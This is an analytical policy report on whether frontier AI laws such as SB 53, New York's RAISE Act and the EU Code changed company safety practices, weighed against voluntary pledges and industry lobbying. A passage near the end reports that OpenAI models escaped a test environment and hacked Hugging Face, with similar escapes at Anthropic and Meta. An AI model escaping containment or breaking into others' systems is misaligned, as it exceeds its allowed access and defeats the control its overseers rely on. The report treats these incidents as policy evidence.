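The GDPR also affected measurements of tracking. Researchers usually count trackers with a crawler, a program that visits websites automatically. *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) shows that one large public dataset appears to record a sharp drop in tracking from May 2018. But the dataset's crawler never clicked "accept" on consent banners, so it missed every tracker that a site loaded only after the click. This error cannot explain why Degeling and colleagues found no drop, because it would have made tracking look lower after the deadline.

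Disclosure laws could distort the evidence on AI in the opposite direction. If SB 53 makes a company describe security measures it already had, as probably happened with xAI's longer list, anyone counting published measures will mistake the new disclosures for better security.

### What frontier AI lacks

| Case | What the researchers compared | What differed between them | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
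| Damage caps | Doctors in different states | Whether and when the state adopted a cap | Number of doctors |
| 33/50 programme | 2,034 facilities in the 2011 study | Whether the facility made a commitment | Toxic emissions |
| Endangered species | 1,199 forest plots | Number of woodpecker colonies nearby | Whether and when owners cut trees |
| Sulphur dioxide | Power plants | Cost of low-sulphur coal | Emissions |
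| GDPR | 6,759 websites | Little, as all faced the same date | Policies, trackers and cookies |

The GDPR study had no comparison group, but half of several thousand websites updated their policies in the same month, too many for coincidence to be a serious explanation. Frontier AI has only about a dozen companies to compare, so the similar timing of Anthropic's and xAI's frameworks in December 2025 would prove little by itself. The case for SB 53's influence depends on both companies having named it.

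The AI laws have staggered dates, but each date applies to a large American developer and its main competitors at the same time. If they also sell in Europe, they face the EU's, California's and New York's rules in turn. The Texas cap, by contrast, applied to doctors in Texas but not to doctors in states without a cap.

Being close to SB 53's revenue threshold is the nearest equivalent to living close to woodpeckers. If companies just below the threshold changed their practices sooner than similar companies far below it, that would be good evidence of anticipation. But few companies are just below the threshold, and private ones often do not publish their revenue.

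A more serious gap is that AI companies' behaviour is harder to measure. Surveyors could see whether an owner had cut the trees, and crawlers could count trackers without a website's cooperation. The 33/50 studies relied on what companies reported, but the law required those reports whether or not a company had joined the programme. Outsiders can see which documents an AI company publishes and when it releases a model, but not how well it protects its model weights or what it does with models it uses only internally.

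Safeguards on public models are an exception, because researchers can test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. These tests are the closest AI equivalent to counting trackers. But researchers need results from before companies began to prepare, and they cannot test a model that its developer has withdrawn. Old safety frameworks are much easier to recover, so a study of AI could easily end up like the GDPR one, with records of company documents that go back much further than its records of what companies did.

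## Do voluntary pledges compete with the law as a cause?

Frontier developers promised governments much of what the new laws require before any of those laws applied to them. These voluntary pledges, public commitments that no law requires, could therefore explain practices that might otherwise be credited to a later law. But a company may also sign a pledge because it expects a law, in which case part of the pledge's effect is due to the law.

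### The three main pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* contains the full text. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on new models, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

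The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and others already available, and they did not include a safety framework. They therefore compete with the law more as an explanation for system cards and outside testing than for frameworks.

That October, the G7 governments published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which lists eleven actions for AI developers. It repeats much of the White House list, but adds that developers should have policies for managing risk and disclose them. The code is guidance that any organisation may endorse.

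Sixteen companies made a more specific pledge in May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris. If a company could not keep risks below its thresholds, it would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy the model.

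| Pledge | Date | Deadline | Legislation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | None | EU negotiating the AI Act; no US bill close to passing |
| Hiroshima code | 30 October 2023 | None | EU finalising the AI Act; US executive order issued the same day |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 | Final text of the AI Act the same day; SB 1047 before California's legislature |

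In 2023, the prospect of a US law was vague. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer planned to introduce a bill, according to Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023), but Mondaq's *AI leaders commit to White House supported guidelines* described American legislators as still gathering information. The EU, by contrast, was finalising the AI Act by the time of the Hiroshima code, according to VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*.

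### Three causal pictures

Suppose a law will cover ten out of twenty companies. Eight of those ten signed a pledge beforehand, as did two of the other ten. The companies' average scores for safety practices, out of 100, are:

| | Signed | Did not sign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the law | 65 (8 companies) | 45 (2 companies) | 61 |
| Not covered | 60 (2 companies) | 40 (8 companies) | 44 |

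The covered companies score 17 points higher on average. If an analyst adjusts for the pledge by comparing signatories only with signatories and non-signatories with non-signatories, the gap shrinks to 5 points. Whether the law's effect is 17 or 5 points depends on how the pledge came about.

The pledge may be an independent cause:

*pledge → practice ← law*

Perhaps the White House invited the largest companies to sign a pledge, and a later law happened to cover most of them. If signing raised a company's score by 20 points and the law raised it by 5, it is right to adjust for signing, because an unadjusted comparison would attribute to the law 12 points that the pledge produced.

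The pledge may instead be a channel through which an expected law acts:

*expected law → pledge → practice*

Here the law also has a direct effect of 5 points. Without the prospect of a law, only two of the ten covered companies would have signed, as in the other group. The law therefore led six more companies to sign, and each signature added 20 points for that company, raising the average of the ten by 12 points. The law's full effect is 17 points, but adjusting for the pledge removes 12 of them and leaves only the direct effect.

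In this second picture, adjusting for the pledge may not even recover the law's direct effect. Suppose two companies in each group have leaders who care so much about safety that they would sign with or without the law and score 10 points higher. Both signatories outside the law then have such leaders, and they average 70. Only two of the eight signatories covered by the law have such leaders, so those eight average 67.5. Among signatories, the law now appears to lower scores by 2.5 points, even though its direct effect is to raise them by 5.

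Pledge and law may also follow from a common cause, such as a jump in what AI models can do:

*more capable models → pledge, law and practice*

Companies with the strongest models need better safeguards, governments ask them for pledges, and legislators write laws to cover them. In this scenario, signing has no effect, and the 20-point gap between signatories and others comes from their models. The law's effect is 5 points, and adjusting for the pledge gives the right answer only because the signatories happen to be the companies with strong models. If only half of those companies had signed, the gap among non-signatories would be 16 points. Adjusting for the models' capabilities directly would be better.

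All three pictures fit the same scores, so choosing between them requires evidence about why and when companies signed. California lawmakers introduced SB 53 in January 2025, after all three pledges, so the bill itself can't have caused those signatures. An analyst estimating what would have happened without SB 53 can safely adjust for whether a company had signed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act two years before the first of these pledges, so the Act may have led some companies to sign, and the same adjustment could remove part of its effect.

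Adjusting for whether a company later kept its pledge would still be a mistake, because a company that signed in 2024 may have kept its pledge in 2025 because a law was coming by then.

The White House commitments fit the common-cause explanation fairly well. Their scope depended on how powerful a model was, with GPT-4 as one reference point, and the EU added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act as such models were spreading. Seventeen Chinese developers had made similar safety commitments by the end of 2024, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), though they may have been copying the Seoul pledge or responding to their own government.

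### Did companies keep their White House commitments?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

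The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results. The two figures differ because the introduction lists Palantir among the companies with no points, while the table of scores gives it full marks. Either figure would be the lowest average. At the other end, the 92% average for marking AI-generated content overstates how well companies did, because those that made no audio or image models got the points automatically.

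If signing were enough to produce these practices, all sixteen companies would have adopted them. OpenAI and Apple made the same promise but scored very differently, so something else must have mattered, such as resources, customers or the kind of models a company builds. The pledge may still have contributed, since it could have raised both companies' scores and left them just as uneven. Without it, for example, OpenAI might have scored 60% instead of 83%, and Apple 5% instead of 13%.

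The study can't show how much the pledge contributed, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that did not sign. Part of the search also covered anything a company had done since the start of 2023, six months before the first signatures, so some of the points may reflect practices that predate the pledge. Wang and colleagues call for future pledges to include reports that would clarify whether companies changed their behavior.

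A zero also means only that the researchers found no public evidence. This matters most for model weights, where a company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret. If a company protected its weights from 2023 but described the protections only when SB 53 required it, the pledge could explain why it protected them, and the law could explain why it disclosed how.

### Who met the Seoul deadline?

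About ten of the sixteen original signatories had a framework by the Paris deadline. The Midas Project (2025) reported on 19 February that ten of the sixteen had not fully met the pledge. It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The same group's tracker, as summarised in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), listed six companies as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as falling short.

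This matches METR's list from March 2025, which has frameworks from ten of the original sixteen companies, counting xAI's draft. IBM and Samsung had published documents about AI governance or safety, but not frameworks for severe risks across their models. The other four had published nothing that METR counted.

Few of the companies without a framework produced one afterwards. By November, four more companies had joined the pledge, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that month that eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework, including all three Chinese companies.

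Publishing a framework on time is also weak evidence of its quality. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

### The case for the pledges

All twelve frameworks existed before SB 53 required any company to have one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the Seoul summit, and these helped inspire the Seoul pledge, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). But seven other original signatories published their first framework between the summit and March 2025, and the pledge is the most obvious reason.

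xAI published its draft on 10 February 2025, the day of the deadline, and no law set that date. OpenAI also credited the pledge in advance. In a statement for the Paris summit, OpenAI wrote that it was updating its Preparedness Framework "in keeping with our commitment to the Seoul Framework". That is better evidence than the similar explanation it gave in July, after the update was out, although the EU was already drafting its Code when OpenAI made the first statement.

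The contrast with the White House commitments also supports the Seoul pledge as a cause. Wang and colleagues gave Meta, Cohere and Nvidia zero for protecting model weights at the end of 2024. By March 2025 each company had published a framework, and METR's December 2025 comparison lists security measures for model weights in all three. The Seoul pledge, which set a deadline and required a document, apparently got companies to disclose what the more general White House promise had not. However, METR checked only whether a framework covered the subject, an easier test than Wang and colleagues applied, and it may have used later versions of the frameworks.

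The case for the pledge as a cause is weaker for Nvidia and Magic, two of the four companies that joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added newcomers to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. A company that signed around then and had a framework by March had probably started writing it before it signed.

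### The threat behind the pledges

The opposing argument is that companies made these pledges under threat of regulation. The White House was open about its plans to regulate. The preamble to the July 2023 commitments stated that AI "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement" (reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*). In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges "an important bridge to government action".

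In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, also linked the Seoul pledge to law, welcoming it as a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

These statements show that everyone involved knew laws might follow, but not that companies would have refused to sign without that prospect. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts that when a law is unlikely to pass, companies will take a small voluntary step to discourage a campaign for something stricter. The White House pledge looks like such a step because it was broad, had no deadline and was easy to sign. But companies that simply wanted good publicity would have preferred the same kind of pledge.

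The threat of regulation was much more concrete for the Seoul pledge. The EU had adopted the AI Act before the pledge's deadline, and *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* pointed out in January 2025 that the second draft of the EU's Code already asked signatories to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework" and give it to the AI Office. A company that published a framework in February could use the same document to meet its pledge and prepare for the Code.

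The threat of American regulation receded in the months before the Seoul pledge's deadline. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. If that threat had been the main reason to keep the pledge, companies should have lost interest. Yet xAI published its draft three weeks after the revocation, and ten of the original signatories had frameworks by March. This counts against an American threat as the main cause, but the threat of European regulation was growing at the same time.

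If the AI Act was the real cause, the signatories most exposed to European law should have been the most likely to publish their frameworks. Mistral is based in France but still had no published framework in METR's later list, while Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates each had one. This favours the pledge as the cause, but only slightly, because the Code lets a company send its framework to the AI Office without publishing it in full, and Mistral may have relied on that.

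The best evidence would come from companies that faced only a law or only a pledge. If a frontier developer that had never signed a pledge published a framework just before a law took effect, that would suggest the law was the cause. By late 2025 there was no clear example of this, since all twelve companies with frameworks had signed. The pledge would be the more likely cause if a signatory with no business in Europe or the United States published by the pledge's deadline.

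Later revisions can also help separate the pledges' effect from the law's, because a company that published a framework in February 2025 had already met the Seoul deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists version 1.1 of Meta's framework with the date 14 July 2025, so Meta revised it that summer, although METR's list shows no update. The new version came four days after the final text of the EU's Code and four days before Meta refused to sign the Code. The Seoul deadline can't explain that timing, but the date alone doesn't show that the Code caused the revision.

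### What happened to the pledges once the laws arrived

Companies intended the White House commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The AI Act and SB 53 now cover several of those issues, including the security of model weights and public reports on new models, so a company could argue that at least some of its promises have lapsed. The commitments do not specify whether a state or foreign law counts.

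Anthropic seems to have stopped presenting its risk assessments as fulfilling its White House commitments. Wang and colleagues had praised an Anthropic web page that showed where the White House, Hiroshima and Seoul commitments on risk assessment overlapped. In July 2026, Anthropic's overview still linked its risk assessments to the Hiroshima and Seoul commitments, but not to the White House ones. Either the expiry clause or the change of president could explain the omission.

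The Seoul pledge has no such clause, though it allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, is the clearest case of a company doing so. For each dangerous capability, Anthropic now lists its own plans beside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, for example, it recommends that companies make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and at least one outside review.

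Anthropic also made some promises that depend on its competitors:

- If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay if it has to.
- If one competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

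In Seoul, Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, whatever its competitors did. The new policy is hard to reconcile with that promise. However, Anthropic explained the change publicly, as the pledge requires, and still lists the policy under its Seoul commitments.

xAI also moved away from the Seoul text after the laws arrived. Under the pledge, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a company's thresholds. The June 2026 version of xAI's framework dropped its two numerical conditions for deployment, which makes this harder for outsiders, though the pledge lets companies withhold some sensitive details.

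The timing is consistent with the view that an expected law changes company behavior through pledges. Once the law is in force, a pledge can no longer prevent it or prepare for it, so companies have less reason to promise more than it requires. But Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports in the same revision, and they go well beyond SB 53. Anthropic also said it loosened its other commitments because of competition from less careful developers, a reason that would apply even without SB 53.

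A law could remove that reason by holding every developer to the same level of protection, but SB 53 mostly lets each company choose its own. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties judged whether each developer's safety arguments were adequate, possibly under national regulation.

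## What if companies helped to write the rule?

When a law matches what companies already do, the law may have changed their behavior, or the companies may have shaped the law, which economists call reverse causation. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, was open about this influence. His office wrote in July 2025, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the bill's new requirements would codify voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

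Existing practice can shape a law in several ways. Legislators may copy a common practice because they want every developer to follow it. Companies may lobby against duties that would burden them, so that the final text is close to what they already do. Or a company may lobby for a duty that it already meets but its rivals do not.

| How practice shapes the law | Change at companies that already followed the practice | Change at other companies |
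|---|---|---|
| Legislators codify a common practice | Little | They catch up |
| Lobbying removes costly duties | Little | Little |
| One company's practice becomes everyone's duty | None at that company | Possibly large |

An analyst who studied only the leading companies would find almost no change in any of these cases. The drafting history can help to tell the cases apart.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

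Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Newsom later vetoed it. Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with their concerns, and Meta warned that the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead.

In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) offered its support if lawmakers would scrap a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division, remove criminal penalties, such as those for perjury, and drop a duty on cloud companies to check their customers' identities. It also wanted companies to have 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, and to decide what went into their own safety frameworks. It said most frontier developers already had such frameworks.

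Wiener amended the bill on 15 August "in response to industry advice", as Bustamante recounts, and removed both the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty. Six days later, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new text was halfway between the version it had asked for and the original, and that the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs. This is unusually good evidence that companies shaped a bill, because the request came first and Anthropic compared the result with its request. Other companies were lobbying too, so the changes can't all be attributed to Anthropic.

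Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He did not object to safety frameworks, and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted."

Like the bill Newsom vetoed, SB 53 covers only developers of the largest models, which is the feature he criticised. An earlier draft would have required the Attorney General to propose a remedy if smaller developers posed a catastrophic risk, but lawmakers dropped that clause, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. The veto message therefore does little to explain why SB 53 became so much narrower.

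The working group that Newsom convened after the veto is a better one. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), sets out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". The table compares them with SB 1047 as the legislature passed it and SB 53 as Newsom signed it.

| Duty | SB 1047 | Working group's principles | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
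| Safety framework | Required | More transparency about safety practices | Required of large developers |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Legal protection for outside evaluators | Disclosure of any outside evaluation |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | A reporting system | Within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protection | Protected |
| Full shutdown capability | Required | Not mentioned | Dropped |
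| Safeguards before training starts | Required | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Required | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | Not mentioned | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 roughly matched the working group's advice, keeping the duties the group supported and dropping those it left out. Expert advice could explain most of this narrowing even without lobbying, although companies had opposed some of the dropped duties.

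Audits are harder to explain this way. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the working group called independent risk assessment "essential". Lawmakers added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, soon after the group's report came out, but had removed it by September. CSIS cites this as an example of how fragile such duties are when industry opposes them, but does not name the companies responsible. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also reported that the law became weaker after the tech industry lobbied. The audit requirement is probably the best example of a duty that lobbying removed from SB 53.

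The 15-day deadline also suggests company influence. Anthropic did not get it in 2024, and it still complained about short notice periods in its August letter. A year later, SB 53 used the same number. Wiener may have got it elsewhere, but a matching number is better evidence of influence than a general resemblance.

But Anthropic did not get everything it wanted. In 2024 it proposed that courts should consider the quality of a company's framework when deciding whether the company was liable for a catastrophe. It warned that without an incentive like this, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk little more than public disapproval. SB 53 fines companies that break their own frameworks but has no such liability rule. Anthropic endorsed it anyway. The final law looks more like the parts of SB 1047 that met the least resistance than like one company's plan.

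In August 2025, OpenAI instead asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with the US government (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that the Code already contained many of the requirements that California was considering. If so, SB 53 should have changed little at OpenAI. But OpenAI had a reason to overstate the overlap, because it was seeking an exemption.

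### New York's rewrite

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that Governor Hochul opened negotiations over the RAISE Act with a proposal that nearly copied SB 53. Her proposal removed the bill's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), a requirement for detailed safety standards that reasonably reduce the risk of harm.

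Legislators won back some of the original bill. City & State lists the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which the governor had wanted to extend to 15 days, and two small changes to the wording on frameworks. A developer must explain in detail how it "handles" risks, rather than how it "approaches" them. Legislators also secured a new state office to oversee the law.

The rewrite made some of New York's rules stricter. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions. The first counted a harm as critical only if it killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, and the amended version lowers this to more than 50. The amendment also added public reports on new models and quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, both modelled on California's law. Unlike California's law, it requires large developers to disclose their owners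 and pay towards the cost of supervision. But the law now uses revenue instead of computing costs to decide which companies it covers, which excludes companies that have raised billions but sell little.

It is not always clear who removed a duty. Cooley lists whistleblower protection among Governor Hochul's deletions, but MultiState writes that an earlier amendment had already removed it. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the two bills while New York's was awaiting signature, and it listed whistleblower protection only in California's. The legislature had therefore probably dropped it before Hochul became involved.

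New York's law resembles company practice mainly because Hochul borrowed from a Californian law which already resembled it. The 72-hour deadline is an exception. Lobbyists made "strong efforts" to extend it and failed, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). If developers now adopt 72-hour procedures, it will be hard to argue that the law merely copied what they already did. The best place to look for a law's effect is in duties that companies fought and failed to remove, and Illinois's yearly audit may be another such duty. But a company may oppose a deadline it already meets because it doesn't want to face a fine for missing it once.

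### Drafts of the EU's Code

Drafts of the EU's Code were also close to existing practice. *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), a paper by University of Oxford researchers that CSIS cites, compared the Code's measures with several companies' published frameworks and found a great deal of alignment.

Influence between the Code and the companies' frameworks could have run in either direction. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the Code's first draft appeared in November 2024, so where the Code matches those early versions, the companies' practice came first. But many other companies, including xAI, published their first framework in early 2025, when two drafts were already public, and may have written it to match what they expected the Code to include. Researchers could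 distinguish these cases by dating each practice separately, but not by comparing the draft Code with the frameworks of spring 2025. That comparison also covers only documents, and companies don't always do what they have said in writing they will do.

The final Code softens at least one important duty from the drafts. CSIS describes a heated debate over whether companies must bring in outside evaluators. Companies argued that this went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that they should not "grade their own homework". The final Code keeps the duty but exempts models similar to one already judged safe and companies that cannot find suitable evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic already used outside testers, so the exemptions probably matter more to other signatories.

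California and the EU did not arrive at similar rules independently. Bengio had publicly supported SB 1047 before he joined the work on the Code. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group. The same few companies commented on all of these texts. CSIS calls this "coevolution". So when a practice appears in two laws, the second is weak evidence that regulators came up with the idea themselves.

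### Which bills became law

CSIS compared six state bills with the Code, the Seoul pledge and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that the most burdensome bills had failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". It also suggested that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because New York and Massachusetts quickly changed their own bills to be more like it.

Company influence over the drafting of AI laws affects any attempt to measure what those laws do. Suppose legislators propose ten duties. Companies already perform six of them, and lobbying removes three of the other four. The enacted law has seven duties, only one of which can change what those companies do. A study of their conduct would correctly find that the law had little effect, but this would mostly be a result of the bargaining, so it wouldn't show that AI laws in general do little.

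CSIS's finding rests on only six bills, of which three became law, one was vetoed, and two were still pending when the analysis ended in June 2026. Illinois only partly fits the pattern because its law kept the audit requirement that California and New York dropped. The finding also does not show that the successful bills passed because they matched industry practice. Governors who disliked strict regulation might have blocked the stricter bills even if companies had stayed silent.

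### The bill that never took effect

SB 1047 should be a good test of whether the threat of a law can change how companies behave even if the law is never enacted. Companies had almost eight months to respond to the bill before Newsom vetoed it, and could then keep or drop any changes they had made because of it.

Two frameworks from those months were still on METR's list in March 2025, six months after the veto. Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, and Anthropic's July letter lists the other, by Magic, a smaller developer. But only the dates connect them to SB 1047. The California Senate passed the bill on 21 May, the same day that sixteen companies, including Google, made the Seoul pledge to publish frameworks.

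Companies also kept publishing frameworks after the veto. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of all frameworks that year. But they still had reason to expect a law on frameworks, because Newsom had written that California would "not abandon its responsibility" and the EU was preparing its Code.

A better test would use the duties distinctive to SB 1047, since the veto made those much less likely to become law. No developer is known to have announced a full shutdown capability because of the bill, or to have abandoned one after the veto. The closest candidate for such a change is Anthropic's yearly outside review of its scaling policy, which the company does not attribute to the bill. So no documented change clearly came from SB 1047 and lasted after the veto. Companies may have prepared internally, but they may also have waited,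 which would have been reasonable while the bill's outcome was uncertain.

### A decline that never happens

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that a law can have an effect even if it only requires what companies already do. Without the law, the company wrote, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete.

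Suppose a company scores 70 out of 100 for its safety practices both before and after a law takes effect, but would have slipped to 55 without it. A before-and-after comparison gives an effect of zero, although the law's true effect is 15 points. Comparing the company with a similar one that the law doesn't cover could correct this error. If the second company's score fell from 60 to 45 over the same period, difference-in-differences would give the right answer, 0 − (−15) = 15.

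Frontier AI has few good comparison companies, but researchers could compare practices within one company. If Anthropic is right, practices that the law requires should last while voluntary ones weaken. Two cases from 2026 fit this pattern. In February, Anthropic loosened its voluntary scaling policy, citing competition, but SB 53 still required it to have a compliance framework. In June, xAI dropped its two numerical conditions for deployment, which SB 53 had never required, but it still published a framework and made a firmer promise to report incidents.

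Cost could explain both cases just as well. Refusing to deploy a model costs a company far more than publishing a document, so companies under competitive pressure might give up the expensive promises first, with or without a law. The two explanations lead to different predictions only for practices that are both expensive and compulsory, and SB 53 requires few expensive practices.

Researchers also need to be able to detect retreats. Stelling and colleagues found company commitments too vague to determine whether companies had kept them. SB 53's duty to justify material changes makes retreats somewhat easier to spot, but it started only in 2026. If researchers count more retreats after the law than before it, the increase may simply reflect retreats that would previously have gone unnoticed.

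There is some evidence against Anthropic's argument too. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident did not trigger SB 53's reporting rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but OpenAI disclosed it anyway. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days. Companies evidently disclose some incidents that the law lets them hide. But OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, which would have been hard to keep secret for long.

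### Companies that ask for rules

On 21 August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

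By then, OpenAI was already paying for safeguards of this kind. It said that stricter security for training and testing had required "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that making such measures compulsory could create a "moat" by raising costs for smaller developers, but that they might also be necessary. A company that had just lost control of its models would ask for much the same law as one that wanted to burden its rivals, so it is hard to tell the two motives apart.

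If California grants the request, a before-and-after comparison at OpenAI will probably show no effect, because OpenAI adopted the monitoring before the rule. Any effect would appear at companies that had not yet adopted such monitoring, but the hack might have been enough to make them start without the rule.

OpenAI has become more favourable to regulation in general, which shows that a company's position on one bill can be a poor guide to its position on the next. In its federal blueprint of June 2026, OpenAI proposed writing the main elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then overriding the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that in September the company backed four Californian bills, including one on independent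 safety assessments and one on standards for auditors.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of harm above the casualty and damage thresholds in SB 53, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). xAI had already adopted the same thresholds from that state law in its own framework.

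Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that Anthropic's draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves and would require the government to get a court order to stop a release. Anthropic's June proposal would have let the government block models that failed its tests. The draft bill would also override the three state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic replied that this provision was "not precise enough" and that it would revise it.

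A federal law that overrode the states could test Anthropic's argument about SB 53. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that OpenAI's blueprint might remove the state laws before their federal replacement was ready. During such a gap, American developers could weaken their frameworks without breaking any state law. If several did so within months, that would be strong evidence that the state laws had been keeping them from doing so. If none did, the state laws might have been unnecessary, or the companies might be keeping their frameworks because of EU rules or the coming federal ones.

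## Can a company's documents show which rule they answer?

Companies rarely explain which law led them to change a safety document, but researchers can sometimes work it out from the wording. They look for a phrase, threshold or topic that only one law uses, and find the first version of a company's document that contains it. The law is a plausible source only if that version was written after the law was first drafted.

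METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers. Its key shows whether each passage comes from the EU's rules, from California's SB 53 or from neither. The table does the same for features that a company's framework might contain.

| Feature | California | New York and Illinois | EU Code | What a match suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | Yes | Yes | No | A state law |
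| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by an AI system | Yes | Yes | No | A state law |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes | The Code |
| A security goal naming the attackers to defend against | No | No | Yes | The Code |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No particular law |
| Yearly review of the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No particular law |

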